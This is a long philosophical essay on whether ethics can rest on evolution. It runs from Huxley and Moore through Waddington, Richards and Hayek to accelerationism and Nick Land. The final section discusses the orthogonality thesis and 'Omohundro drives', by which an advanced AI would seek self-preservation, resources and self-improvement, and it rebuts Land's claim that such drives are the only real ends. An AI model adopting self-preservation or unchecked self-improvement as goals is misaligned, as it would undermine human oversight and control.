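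Huxley also did not think that more self-restraint is always better. If he imagines himself in the place of a man who has robbed him, he wants very much not to go to prison, so the golden rule would have him let the robber go. A society that followed the rule this strictly could not enforce any law. He says that people can follow it, even partially, only when they are protected by a society that does not.

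### The reply that morality evolved too

An obvious reply to Huxley is that gardeners are also products of nature. If conscience evolved, the ethical process is part of the cosmic process and cannot be opposed to it.

Huxley accepted the premise that humans are part of nature, and said that nobody had taken more trouble than he had to defend it. But he wrote that if logic forbids one part of nature to oppose another, "I am sorry for logic", because such opposition plainly happens. The Forth Bridge is a product of nature working through engineers, and every breeze and tide strains it. A footnote gives the simpler example of a man pulling on both ends of a string to break it. His right arm works against his left, although both draw their energy from the same body. Huxley's answer is a good one, because two things can have a common source and still conflict, and knowing the source does not tell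 anyone which side to take.

The American philosopher John Dewey made a better objection in an 1898 essay, also called *Evolution and Ethics*. Dewey agreed with Huxley that fitness depends on conditions, and pointed out that people's conditions now include laws, customs and the expectations of their neighbours. A ruthless man may have been fit among animals, but he is badly adapted to a town with police. Dewey argued that if all the existing conditions are counted, the fittest are the best, and "the unfit is practically the anti-social". He imagined an early tribe considering whether to kill its sick and aged so that it can fight better. Its leader urges the tribe to keep them, because caring for them will teach foresight and create a loyalty that no rival group can match.

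Dewey was right that Huxley tended to measure fitness against an environment that had disappeared. He also pointed out that Huxley said both that the struggle for existence had ended within civilized society and that it remained a tenacious enemy there, although Huxley could answer that the instincts have outlasted the conditions. But Dewey himself judges what is best by whether it maintains existing social conditions "in their integrity", and some conditions do not deserve to be maintained. In a slave-owning society, a hard overseer may be well adapted to the laws and customs, while a neighbour who hides runaways is anti-social. Dewey does say that a fit person must be ready for conditions that are coming, but this makes the neighbour fit only if slavery is about to end. Hiding runaways would still be right if slavery were going to last another five hundred years, so the reason for thinking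 it right can't be that it is adaptive.

Huxley also overstated his case. In a passage that Dewey quotes, he says that virtuous conduct is "in all respects" opposed to what brings success in the struggle. If that were true, failure would be reliable evidence of virtue. His own Prolegomena contradicts this, saying that tribes with the best internal order and the most loyal members tended to outlast the others. He needed only the weaker claim that the fittest are not always the best, and his example of a cooling world left to lichens and algae is enough to show that.

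Huxley said little about where his own standard came from. The week after the lecture, The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* heartily agreed that people should not copy nature, but complained that he had not made his ethical assumptions "fully intelligible". The closest he came to explaining them was a comparison with beauty. He said that explaining how the sense of beauty evolved would neither strengthen nor weaken anyone's intuition that one thing is beautiful and another ugly, and he evidently thought moral judgement worked the same way.

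### Moore's open question

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, made that unexamined standard his main subject. He wanted to know what the word "good" stands for, rather than how people use it, which a dictionary could report. His answer was that "good is good, and that is the end of the matter", because he held that good is a simple notion, as yellow is. A person can define a horse by listing its parts and properties, and can even explain a chimaera to someone who has never heard of one by describing a lioness with a goat's head growing from her back and a snake for a tail. Yellow and good cannot be explained this way because they have no parts to list.

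The naturalistic fallacy, as Moore sums it up in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the book's second chapter, consists in identifying this simple notion with some other notion. His argument that it is a mistake is now known as the open question argument. In the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he tries it on the proposal that being good means being something "we desire to desire". Applied to evolution, it runs as follows:

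1. Suppose that "better" means the same as "more evolved".
2. Then "more evolved conduct is better" says only that more evolved conduct is more evolved.
3. The question "This conduct is more evolved, but is it better?" would also be pointless, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
4. But the question is not pointless. People understand it, can doubt the answer and can look for reasons on either side.
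5. So "better" does not mean the same as "more evolved".

The same steps work if one replaces "more evolved" with "fitter", "more pleasant" or "more widely approved of". Moore expected readers who tried several definitions to see that the result is always the same. This only generalizes from the cases tried, so a critic can always say that the right definition has not been found yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) answers that the argument becomes more persuasive as more of the leading candidates fail. The generalization hardly matters for evolutionary ethics, because anyone can test the definitions at issue.

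In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore allows that what we desire to desire may in fact always be good. He denies only that this is true by definition. By the same reasoning, more evolved conduct may always be better, but not by definition, so anyone who believes it has to give evidence.

Moore's argument also applied to his own definition of what a person ought to do, which was whatever will produce the most good possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1904 that "we ought to do what will produce the most good" is not an empty statement either, and Moore gave up the definition. Russell's point also applies to the step from "A is better than B" to "we ought to help A win".

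### What Moore found in Spencer

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore is more hesitant to accuse Spencer of the naturalistic fallacy than his reputation suggests. He says at the start that Spencer is not the clearest example and that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would be a better one. He chose Spencer because readers knew him.

Moore's case against Spencer rests on the end of the second chapter of *The Data of Ethics*. After arguing that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, Spencer says that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative, and presents this as an implication of the theory of evolution. Moore points out that Spencer has tried to show that such conduct is more evolved but has given no argument that more evolved conduct is better. Moore thinks that only the influence of the naturalistic fallacy can explain why Spencer failed to notice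 this gap. But he also calls Spencer's language "extremely loose", and does not claim that Spencer definitely held "better" and "more evolved" to be identical.

Moore is cautious partly because Spencer's next chapter makes pleasure the standard. Moore says that Spencer is a hedonist there, someone who holds that only pleasure is good in itself. Moore suspects that Spencer may also have thought that "good" simply means "pleasant", which would be the same fallacy with a different definition. He finds some support in Spencer's remark that virtue can be defined only in terms of happiness.

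Moore then asks whether the evolutionist and the hedonist in Spencer agree with each other. Spencer treats two conditions as enough to show that more evolved conduct is better. The conduct must produce more life, and life must contain more pleasure than pain. If pleasure is the only good, these conditions are not enough. Imagine three ways of life, with invented figures for the quantity of life (Spencer's length multiplied by breadth) and for the surplus of pleasure over pain in each unit of it:

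| Way of life | Quantity of life | Surplus pleasure per unit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Y | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Z | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

All three lives are worth living. X ranks first under Spencer's two conditions because it contains the most life. A hedonist ranks Y first because it contains twice as much pleasure as X, though less than half as much life. X and Z contain equal pleasure, so a hedonist has no reason to prefer either, but X ranks higher under Spencer's conditions. Anyone who prefers X to Z must think that more life is worth having apart from the pleasure in it. Moore concludes that Spencer leaves his readers unsure whether he still believes that the more evolved is better simply because it is more evolved.

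Spencer could reply that cases like Y don't arise. He thought that more capable creatures enjoy themselves more, so he would expect the surplus per unit to rise with the quantity of life. The two rankings would agree if it did, or if X contained 3,000 units of life instead of 1,000. But Spencer would have to show that they agree in general, which depends on how much pleasure different lives contain. Moore calls this an "extremely difficult generalisation".

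In summing up, Moore grants that Spencer is "most clearly and most often conscious" of the view that pleasure is the sole good and evolution is the best guide to it. Spencer's modern defenders agree that this was his main view. Moore adds that Spencer never properly argued for it. That complaint is fair about the link between evolution and pleasure, but less fair about pleasure as the standard, because Spencer's reversed examples of the pickpocket and the nurse are at least an argument.

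### Hume, Frankena and the case of water

David Hume's point is older and narrower than Moore's, though people often cite the two for the same point. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarked that writers on morals begin with statements about what is and is not the case, then switch without warning to statements about what ought and ought not to be. He thought they owed their readers an explanation of how conclusions about what ought to be could follow from premises about what is.

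Hume's point is that a conclusion about what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what is good or right. Which such premises are true is a separate question. A writer who openly adds "whatever increases happiness is good" has met Hume's requirement and can go on to argue about that premise. A writer who holds that "good" simply means "more evolved" needs no added premise, since on that view a statement about evolution already is a statement about goodness. Moore's argument is directed at this second position. Philosophers have continued to look for other ways to derive an "ought" from facts, and the historian of science Robert Richards later claimed to have done so from facts about human evolution.

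In 1939 the American philosopher William Frankena objected that Moore's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Identifying goodness with pleasantness is a mistake only if the two are different, so someone has to show that they differ before accusing anyone of a fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore could and did reply that "pleasure is good" does not look like an empty truth such as "pleasure is pleasure". Frankena's objection still shows that the word "fallacy" proves nothing by itself, and that Moore's case depends entirely on the open question.

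The open question can mislead, because a correct definition is not always obvious. A child can recognize circles for years without being able to say that every point on a circle is the same distance from its centre. If "good" were like "circle", a true definition of it might seem doubtful at first. Defenders of Moore answer that the doubt should then fade, as it does when the child understands the definition of a circle and sees that it fits what she meant all along. This does not happen with "good" and "pleasant". Even people who are convinced that pleasure is the only good can see that others might intelligibly dispute it.

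Since the 1970s, the most influential objection has been that Moore failed to distinguish concepts from properties. Water is H2O, but "water" and "H2O" are different concepts, and people used the first for thousands of years before anyone had the second. The question "This is water, but is it H2O?" was an open one for early chemists, even though water and H2O are the same substance. Some philosophers argue that goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though no definition of the word reveals it.

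One of the two replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Derek Parfit's. He argued that the idea of water has a gap that chemistry could fill. It is roughly the idea of whatever stuff explains how rivers and lakes behave, and chemistry found that stuff. He thought the idea of goodness has no such gap, because being good is not being whatever plays some explanatory role.

The other reply is a thought experiment about two worlds. If a liquid in another world behaved like water but had a different chemical make-up, people there who called it "water" would be talking about a different substance and would not be contradicting us. Now suppose that a different property played the explanatory role of goodness in each world. If a person here said that lying to spare someone's feelings is good and a person there said that it is not, most people would think that the two disagreed. So "good"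 does not seem to refer to a property in the way "water" refers to a substance. Philosophers disagree about whether such replies succeed.

Whether goodness is a natural property matters less for evolutionary ethics than one might expect. Chemists won acceptance for the claim that water is H2O by showing that it explained how water behaves, not merely that it might be true. Someone who thinks that goodness is fitness would need comparable evidence that fitness explains what people recognize as good and bad, and most of the evidence is against this. Sidgwick's ranking of species by age and numbers is one difficulty, and the lions that kill cubs are another. If goodness is a natural property, it is probably not fitness, and happiness would be a much more promising candidate.

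### What happens to the four claims

These objections do the most damage to the claim that goodness and fitness are identical. If the claim is a definition, it fails Moore's test, because anyone can understand the question whether a more evolved society is a better one. It may escape that test if it is a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, but then it has to fit actual cases of goodness, and Sidgwick showed in 1876 that the capacity to survive fits them badly.

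The three critics did little to weaken the process claim, which rests on the fairness of a competition and not on the merits of the winner. Moore's question does apply to it, since people can sensibly ask whether the result of a fair competition is justified, so the process claim is not true by definition. Its defender can accept this and argue for fairness as a moral principle in its own right. Huxley's garden analogy raises a further difficulty about who set the rules and who was excluded when the competition began.

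*Naturalistic Ethics* considerably weakens the inevitability claim, whose forecasts often rest on the idea that evolution is a law of nature that drives things upwards. Natural selection does follow a law, in that certain conditions lead to certain results, but the paper treats the rise from simple creatures to human beings as a historical event that depended on conditions on earth. Under other conditions, the same law would produce decline or the extinction of humanity. When some of Moore's contemporaries claimed that Europeans had proved themselves a "higher" race by outliving the native peoples of North America, he commented drily, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

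Sidgwick had noticed a more practical problem with such forecasts, which was that the people most confident of having found the law of social progress could not agree on what came next. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, and Spencer both believed they had discovered this law. Comte concluded that government must regulate more and more as societies develop, while Spencer concluded that it should do little besides preventing interference and enforcing contracts.

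The advice in the inevitability claim is no better supported than the forecast. Huxley believed that the earth would eventually pass its peak and that the state of nature would then prevail again over everything people had built. He thought this defeat was inevitable, but still concluded that people should keep up the garden for as long as they can.

Moore explicitly exempts the remaining claim, the indicator claim, from the charge of fallacy. In *Naturalistic Ethics* he says that someone may hold without confusion that being more evolved is a sign of being better, though not the same thing, because the two go together. He expects little to come of this claim, because one would first have to work out which things are good and how good each is, and anyone who had done that would be unlikely to need evolution as a guide to getting more of them. He also warns that even if evolution has been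 progress on the whole, not every difference between the later and the earlier need be an improvement.

The warning is sound, but Moore is too quick to call the indicator useless. Doctors know what a heart attack is and still use a blood test to detect one, because the test is easier than examining the heart directly. The happiness of a whole society, or of people not yet born, is much harder to observe than which firms or customs are spreading. If success were known to correlate with happiness, it would be a useful indicator of it.

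But doctors trust the blood test because researchers compared its results with hearts they had examined by other means. Someone who uses success as a sign of goodness needs a similar comparison, drawn from cases where we can judge both who won and how good the outcome was. How often success and goodness coincide is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between parasites and bakeries.

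## Later attempts to rest ethics on evolution

After Moore's criticism, people still looked to evolution for moral guidance, but they were under more pressure to explain how it could support moral conclusions. The British biologists Julian Huxley and C. H. Waddington tried to do so during the Second World War, and the American historian of science Robert J. Richards and the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek tried in the 1980s. Of the four, Hayek claimed the least and has the best case.

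### Julian Huxley and evolutionary progress

Fifty years after Thomas Huxley's Romanes Lecture, his grandson Julian Huxley, a zoologist, gave the 1943 lecture and argued that the direction of evolution can guide people after all.

Julian Huxley did not think that everything that survives is good. He thought most lineages specialize in one way of life until they can hardly change further. Progress, which he considered much rarer, reaches "a higher degree of organization" and still leaves room for further advance. He inferred that it is right to "realize ever new possibilities in evolution", especially those that people value for their own sake.

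Julian Huxley's best reason for bringing evolution into ethics was that conscience needs an outside check. He accepted the psychoanalytic view that conscience forms in early childhood, out of a child's conflicts with its parents, and a conscience formed that way may be cruel or fixed on trivial things. A man who feels guilty about resting on a Sunday can't find out whether the guilt is deserved by consulting the same feeling. Huxley thought facts about the direction of evolution could supply the "ultimate guarantees" that people were using the labels "right" and "wrong" correctly.

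The main objection is that evolution has no single direction that could serve as a moral guide. *Science and Ethics*, a Gifford lecture with the same title as a book by the biologist C. H. Waddington, counts hundreds of trends, including extinction. Insects settled long ago into forms that work, and they will probably outlast us. A biologist who says we shouldn't imitate insects because they have stopped evolving has already assumed, without learning it from insects, that changing is better than staying the same. The lecture argues that Julian Huxley's moral preferences enter his definition through the words "higher" and "advance". It adds that Marxists also claimed to take their ethics from the scientific study of nature but arrived at a very different morality.

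Julian Huxley could reply that "higher" can be purely descriptive, meaning, for instance, that an organism has more control over its surroundings and depends less on their staying the same. Biologists could then check whether some lineages have more of this control and independence than others. But one could still ask Moore's question, whether more control is good, and the answer presumably depends on what the creature does with it. Julian Huxley's phrase about possibilities that people value for their own sake avoids this difficulty and makes his conclusion attractive. It also means that people are using their own values to choose which evolutionary possibilities to pursue.

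People can correct a harsh conscience without appealing to evolution. Freud said that the super-ego, his name for the part of the mind that takes over the parents' authority, could be ruthless from what he called the point of view of morality. A man who feels guilty about resting on Sundays can also judge his conscience morally, by asking whether his rest harms anyone.

The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse is much friendlier to this tradition than Moore was. In *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, Ruse (2009) writes that it could be an enlightened position, but that its justification fails. That justification assumes that evolution is progressive, which he thinks is far from obvious.

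### Waddington and the function of morality

Waddington, an embryologist and geneticist, tried to explain why the direction of evolution should have any authority over moral beliefs. He set out his view in an essay in *Nature* and expanded it into the book *Science and Ethics* (1942). According to the physicist J. D. Bernal, quoted in a review of the book, Waddington equated the feeling that something is good with satisfying the demands of the super-ego, and defined objective good by the direction of evolution. The theory became well known enough for C. S. Lewis to use it in his novel *That Hideous Strength* (1945), where a villain quotes Waddington to argue that it makes no sense to call the direction of evolution bad.

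Waddington defended his theory before a meeting of philosophers in May 1942, with C. D. Broad of Cambridge in the chair. Broad (1942), in *The Relations Between Science and Ethics*, found Waddington's statements extremely abstract, and put together the best version he could from what emerged in the discussion:

1. Young children come to feel guilt or approval about kinds of action by finding out how their parents react to them.
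2. These feelings enable people to live together. That is their function, as it is the function of the lungs to aerate the blood.
3. Over the whole of history, moral beliefs have also kept social relations changing in a certain main direction.
4. A moral belief that does not help with this is failing to perform its function, and that is what we mean, or should mean, by calling it false.

People evolve biologically and also by teaching and learning from one another. In *The Ethical Animal*, Waddington (1960) argued that this second method works only in creatures that can take on ethical ideas. He therefore thought that the broad trends of evolution provide a framework for thinking about ethics.

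The appeal to function improves on Julian Huxley's version. People routinely judge things by their functions, and no one suspects a fallacy. A heart that doesn't pump is a bad heart whatever its owner thinks of it, and a diet can be delicious and still fail to nourish. If morality has a function in the same sense, a scientist could compare the moral codes of two societies without first assuming that one of them is right.

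But a belief can perform its function well and still be false. A man who believes that every wild mushroom is poisonous is wrong, even though the belief helps keep him alive, which is much of the purpose of beliefs about food. Slavery is as much a problem for Waddington as it was for Dewey, because the belief that slaves owe their masters obedience may help to hold a society together. To call that belief false, Waddington has to say that slavery runs against the main direction of history, and then he needs to know what that direction is and why it matters.

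Broad treated claims about how societies have changed, and what part moral beliefs played, as matters for sociology and psychology. The claim that a moral belief is correct if it keeps society moving in the same direction is an ethical one. It does not follow from the others, and Broad could not find "the slightest trace of self-evidence" in it. He thought the only way to support it with evidence was to collect cases where something is clearly good and check whether those things further social evolution. Anyone who did that would have to be able to recognize goodness without the theory.

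Broad also doubted that the standard would be useful. He imagined a man with a limited income who can either pay a pension to his old nurse or pay for a better education for his gifted son, and asked how knowing the predominant direction of social change throughout human history would help him decide. Waddington answered that all moral standards are hard to apply to particular cases. Broad thought this was a matter of degree, since a utilitarian would at least know to ask how much the pension would help the nurse and how much the schooling would help the boy.

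*What the Biological Sciences Can and Cannot Contribute to Ethics*, by the biologist Ayala (2009), distinguishes the question of whether biology determines people's capacity to judge actions right or wrong from the question of whether it determines the norms they accept. This distinction helps to explain where Waddington goes wrong. He has a fair case that cultural evolution needs creatures with that capacity, but it needs them whether their norms are kind or cruel, so this gives him no way to choose among norms.

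### Richards and the evolved "ought"

The historian of science Robert Richards thought philosophers were wrong to call it a fallacy to infer values from facts. He published "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" in 1986 and that same year restated the argument in response to five critics in "Justification Through Biological Faith".

Richards begins with a supposition. Selection among families and groups, he supposes, has made human beings care about the welfare of their community, help people in distress at some cost to themselves, and approve when others do so. He doesn't try to prove this. He asks readers to grant it, because his aim is to show that if it is true, moral conclusions follow. His first argument goes like this:

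1. Selection gave people rules for practical reasoning as well as rules of logic. One of them leads from "this action would help the community" to "I ought to do it".
2. Trying to save this drowning child would help the community.
3. So I ought to try to save this child.

If someone disputes the rule in the first step, Richards has a second argument to support it:

1. Selection has made human beings fundamentally altruistic.
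2. If something is fundamentally of a certain kind, it ought to act in the way that belongs to that kind.
3. So human beings ought to act altruistically.

He says that the second premise here is not a moral principle but a general rule for using concepts.

Critics replied that an "ought" of this general kind only predicts. People say that a kettle ought to be boiling by now, but they don't blame the kettle if it isn't. In his original essay Richards assumed that "ought" means the same in ethics as it does in science, where it expresses what we expect from things with a known structure. On that reading his second premise is plausible, since a creature that selection has made altruistic will probably behave altruistically, but the conclusion is only a forecast. If a man strolls past the drowning child, the forecast was mistaken, but the argument hasn't shown that he acted immorally. Moore never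 denied that biology could predict behaviour. If the premise uses "ought" in its moral sense instead, it is no longer a harmless rule about concepts, and it looks false, because a man who is fundamentally a bully ought not to bully.

Richards answers that all justification ends in something similar. Philosophers defend a system of logic, he says, by showing that it agrees with judgements in which people are already confident, and moral rules should be defended in the same way. When William Hughes objected that people disagree about moral principles far more than about logical ones, Richards cited an experiment on scientists with no formal training in logic. About 11% of them failed to recognize that "if A then B; A; therefore B" is valid, and almost 60% failed to recognize that "if A then B; not B; therefore not A" is valid. Richards concluded that moral disagreement does not count against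 moral principles, since people can fail to recognize sound principles of either kind.

The experiment helps him against Hughes, but it hurts the larger argument. Most of those scientists did not see that the second inference is valid, so its validity does not depend on what people are disposed to accept. They can also discover their mistake by working through cases. If moral rules are like that, the reasons for accepting them must be something other than the fact that selection disposed people to follow them.

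Another of the five, the philosopher Alan Gewirth, pointed out that selection also instilled murderous impulses. Richards agreed, but said that these are different motives from the altruistic ones and arose from different selection pressures. That is a good answer to the complaint that his theory explains too much, but it does not show why the altruistic motives, and not the murderous ones, belong to what human beings fundamentally are. If both are equally natural, Richards is choosing between them when he counts only the altruistic ones as fundamental.

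Richards makes that choice by the standard that morality is concern for the community's good. He jokingly imagines a future in which altruism has disappeared and people have adopted what he calls the Southern Californian code, "if it feels good, do it", as their highest moral principle. He thinks we would call such people moral in name only, and most readers will agree. But by his own rule, if their descendants evolved to be fundamentally self-indulgent, they ought to live that way. Richards refuses to say this because it conflicts with the standard he already holds.

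Even as a standard, concern for the community leaves a lot undecided. In Richards's view, an act is moral if the agent intends to serve the community, and culture supplies the beliefs about who belongs to it and what would help. He accepts that an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin every year for the good of the community acted morally in this sense, and that two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may both do so. His theory is meant for judging motives, and he leaves lists of dos and don'ts to others. That is a reasonable limit, but anyone deciding whether to stop the sacrifice would also have to consider the victim.

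Ruse started from much the same biology and drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks that morality is an adaptation, like hands and teeth, and has no further justification. In his view, our genes give us the illusion that it has one, because people who saw through the illusion would stop being moral. He thus gives up the attempt to show that evolution supports any moral claim.

### Hayek on traditions that survive

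The economist F. A. Hayek defended a more modest position in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argued that some traditions have survived because they helped the groups that followed them to grow, and that they hold more knowledge than any planner could collect. Scholars have some doubt about how much of the book is his own, because his editor, W. W. Bartley, took a substantial part in it. Berking, in *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, reports that the planners of the German edition of Hayek's collected works at first debated whether to include it. Hayek had made the central argument about evolution in earlier books, though, so this doubt hardly affects whether the argument is his.

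In Hayek's account, human instincts suit small bands whose members know each other and share aims. Large societies depend on rules that often frustrate those instincts, such as respect for private property and for contracts with strangers. Nobody designed these rules, and hardly anyone understood their effects. Groups that happened to follow them traded more widely, fed more people and took in outsiders, and the rules spread along with the groups. Hayek points out that culture passes on acquired habits, as Spencer wrongly thought biology did, and that people can learn these habits from many others besides their parents.

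Hayek's claim about knowledge comes from his economics. When flour becomes more expensive, a baker uses less of it, and he doesn't need to know whether the cause was a drought or a railway strike. Prices let millions of people respond to facts even though each person knows only a tiny part of them. Hayek thought customs could work similarly, by preserving the results of trials that nobody recorded.

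Maize illustrates this well, though the example isn't Hayek's. Cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally boiled it with lime, which makes its niacin available to the body. Europeans took the crop home without the method, and many of the poor who came to live on maize developed pellagra, which can be fatal. No sixteenth-century cook could have explained what the lime was for, but an observer who dismissed it as superstition for that reason would have been seriously mistaken.

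Hayek concludes that reformers should carry the burden of proof. He still allows people to examine, criticize and reject traditional rules piece by piece, partly because governments have so often interfered with the process that selected those rules. He also denies that surviving traditions are "necessarily 'good'", and remarks that cockroaches have survived for a long time too. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* recommends Hayek's book as a plea for intellectual modesty, which is probably the best way to read it.

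This is the most defensible version so far of the claim that survival indicates goodness, because it gives a reason why survival might be evidence of something critics can't see. A tradition that has lasted through famines, wars and changes of ruler has been tested in ways that nobody could have arranged deliberately. The strength of that evidence depends on what the tradition had to do to survive.

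A practice's survival shows at least that it did not ruin the groups that had it, under the conditions they faced, but it may not have helped them. A people with rich soil and a good harbour can flourish and carry all its customs abroad, including some that did it slight harm. Hayek himself says it would be wrong to assume that evolved rules always promote survival. He says economic analysis has to show how particular rules do. A practice's success also does not show that people's reasons for it are true. Hayek did not believe in a personal God, but he thought that religions had preserved useful rules long enough for their benefits to appear.

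Conditions also change. Someone who eats plenty of meat and vegetables gets niacin without the lime, so he no longer needs the old recipe to prevent pellagra. Hayek gives the example of poor country families who used to respond to a little extra income by having more children to support them in old age. Some of those who moved to the edges of growing cities kept up the habit. The instincts Hayek distrusts are an even clearer case. Solidarity within small bands lasted far longer than markets have, but he calls the feelings behind it anachronistic because most people no longer live in such bands. A defender of an old property rule therefore has to show that conditions still resemble the ones in which it succeeded.

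Hayek doesn't consistently treat long survival as a merit either. He says that state socialism prevailed in ancient Egypt for two thousand years, and he blames it for the country's stagnation. Few economic systems have lasted longer. He could answer that Egypt merely lasted while trading societies grew, but that would make growth the test and give age by itself very little weight.

Growth is an awkward test when one group grows at the expense of another. Suppose two valleys hold 1,000 people each, and the people of one valley take up raiding, drive the others out to starve, and increase to 1,500. The raiders' customs have spread, but the total population has fallen from 2,000 to 1,500. A later observer who looked only at the raiders' valley would see a successful tradition.

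Hayek knew about this problem. He writes that the displacement of one group by another has "often been bloody", citing European colonists and Native Americans. He thinks it need not be, because people who can get more out of the land can afford to pay its occupants nearly as much as, or more than, the occupants had earned from it by hard work. He also grants that the practices that helped groups multiply may have included infanticide and abandoning the old and sick. Given these concessions, we cannot infer from a practice's survival how it treated the people who are no longer there.

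A practice can also succeed by harming people within its own society. *Hayek and the Forces of History*, a sympathetic essay, gives the example of modern rent seekers, who use politics to gain an advantage over everyone else. A tariff that raises the price of bread for millions may last for generations because a few thousand farmers fight hard to keep it.

The best way to rescue the argument is to ask how a practice spread. If outsiders adopted it when they could have refused, that is some evidence that it serves the people who live by it. If it spread by conquest, its success may show mainly that the conquerors had better weapons. Hayek offers evidence of the first kind: poor people in developing countries move to the shanty towns around large cities, even though life there is hard. He calls such choices the only thing close to an objective assessment of whether civilization is worth having.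 They are better evidence than a population figure, but they show only that the movers preferred the city to whatever they had, which may have been very little if someone else had taken their land.

His most urgent argument is that only a market economy can feed the world's present population, so abolishing it would condemn a large part of mankind to poverty and death. This argument doesn't infer that markets are good from their survival. If his economics is right, anyone who thinks mass starvation is bad has a very strong reason to keep markets, however recently they arose.

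### What each writer had to add

All four of these writers reject something that selection produced, and they need a standard of their own to do so. Julian Huxley passes over the insects because he values progress. Waddington would reject a moral code that held a society together but moved it in the wrong direction, so he needs morality to have a particular function and history to have a particular direction. Richards admits that selection gave us murderous impulses, but rejects them in favour of the community's good.

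Hayek comes closest to using selection's own measure, since he looks to the number of people a system can sustain, which is close to the number of copies it leaves. In places he suggests that there is no point in asking whether what increases our numbers is really good. Yet he also writes that "we can hardly claim" that increasing mankind is good in some absolute sense, and his case against socialism assumes that his readers would mind if millions starved. *Bridging the Gap Between Evolution and Natural Law*, by another sympathetic reader, suggests completing his liberalism with an ethic that goes beyond evolution without contradicting it. Hayek would lose little by accepting, because his advice to be slow to discard what one doesn't understand is sensible on almost any view of what is good. But a reformer can meet the burden of proof only after both sides agree on what a tradition is supposed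 to be good for.

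## Accelerationists: growth and competition as the guide

Accelerationists use growth to attack whatever slows it down, including most attempts to restrain AI, whereas Hayek used it to defend old rules that few people understood. Accelerationists disagree about what growth is for. The English philosopher Nick Land thinks it serves no human purpose. The early writers of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, think it follows a tendency built into the universe, and the American investor Marc Andreessen thinks it makes people richer and healthier. Andreessen's version is the only one that gives most people a reason to want more growth, and it depends least on evolution.

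### Nick Land: growth for its own sake

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and co-founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave culture. His 1994 talk *Meltdown* described capitalism as a runaway process that builds machine intelligence out of human activity. Most of the talk is in dense science-fiction slang, and The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) reports that few people at the time had any idea what he meant.

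Land argues in the talk that capital keeps its human features only because it is still underdeveloped, and that man is "a problem, drag" for it to overcome. He also describes the process as an infection, which one could judge from above only if insulated from it. On his account nobody stands outside capitalism, so "viral efficiency is the terminal criterion", meaning that the only test left is how well capitalism spreads.

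This comes close to the identity claim, and the reasoning is poor. A man in bed with flu is not insulated from it, but he still knows that it is bad for him. Fever can cloud his judgement, and living in a market society may shape what people want. These influences give people reason to check their judgements more carefully, but they don't justify adopting the virus's rate of reproduction as the standard.

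Land describes the mechanism more calmly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. A thermostat works by negative feedback, turning the heating off when a room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change instead, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry have amplified each other in this way throughout the modern age. For example, cheaper goods bring in more customers, whose money pays for machines that make the goods cheaper still. Land writes that the loop "grows in order to grow", and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

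Land calls this loop nihilistic, which suggests that he may not consider it good. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, an October 2025 interview, he also says that "the acceleration isn't progress" and describes it as a kind of entropy. His most consistent claim is that the process is inevitable. He told Sobchak that people cannot command it and that the only agency they have left is to cooperate with it.

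Land protects that forecast with a definition. In 1848 Karl Marx said he favoured free trade as a means of hastening the revolution, and in 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism that would keep the technology but abandon capitalism. Land dismissed their idea because anything able to keep feeding acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". If a planned economy one day outgrew every market economy, he could call it capital and say he had been right. No event could refute such a forecast, so it is not much use to anyone deciding what to do.

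### Built in Hell

In a 2015 blog post called "Hell-Baked", Land accepted the label "Social Darwinist", which very few people have done. He used it to mean that Darwinian processes have no limits that matter to us. He argued that only the culling of enormous numbers of creatures has ever produced anything complex, and inferred that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He added that when the culling eases, whatever it built decays.

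This is partly true as a history of eyes and brains. But Sidgwick's point about moral beliefs applies to organs and talents too, since how a thing came about does not settle what it is worth or how to look after it. Surgeons learned a great deal about wounds from wars, and hospitals can use that knowledge without another war. Huxley's cabbages did not decay when gardeners replaced the struggle for existence. By calling selection "Hell", Land also judges it by some other standard, since nothing about it would be hellish if selection were the only standard of value.

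### Intelligence as the only lasting end

Land's other argument is against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. On this view a machine far cleverer than any human might care only about making paperclips. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and use them efficiently. Land thinks these "Omohundro drives" are the only purposes there are. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the core of the argument, which, together with Land's related posts, runs roughly like this:

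1. Almost any goal requires self-preservation, resources, efficiency and creativity.
2. Nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something that began as a means.
3. So these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".
4. A mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete a mind that serves any other goal.
5. So intelligence increasing itself is the only end that lasts.

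The second step undermines the third. Parental love presumably spread because loved children were more likely to survive, but parents now love their children for their own sake, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. If a means can become an end, there are more ends than Land allows. The first step does not help him either, because people can need the same means for different ends, as a nurse and a gambler both need money but want it for very different things.

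The fourth step is a forecast, and it is less obvious than it looks, because a mind that cares about paperclips also has good reason to improve itself first. Similarly, a man who saves for the love of saving and one who saves for his grandchildren have bank balances that look the same until the second man starts paying school fees. How much those payments set him back in a competition depends on how closely his rivals are following and whether they can harm him.

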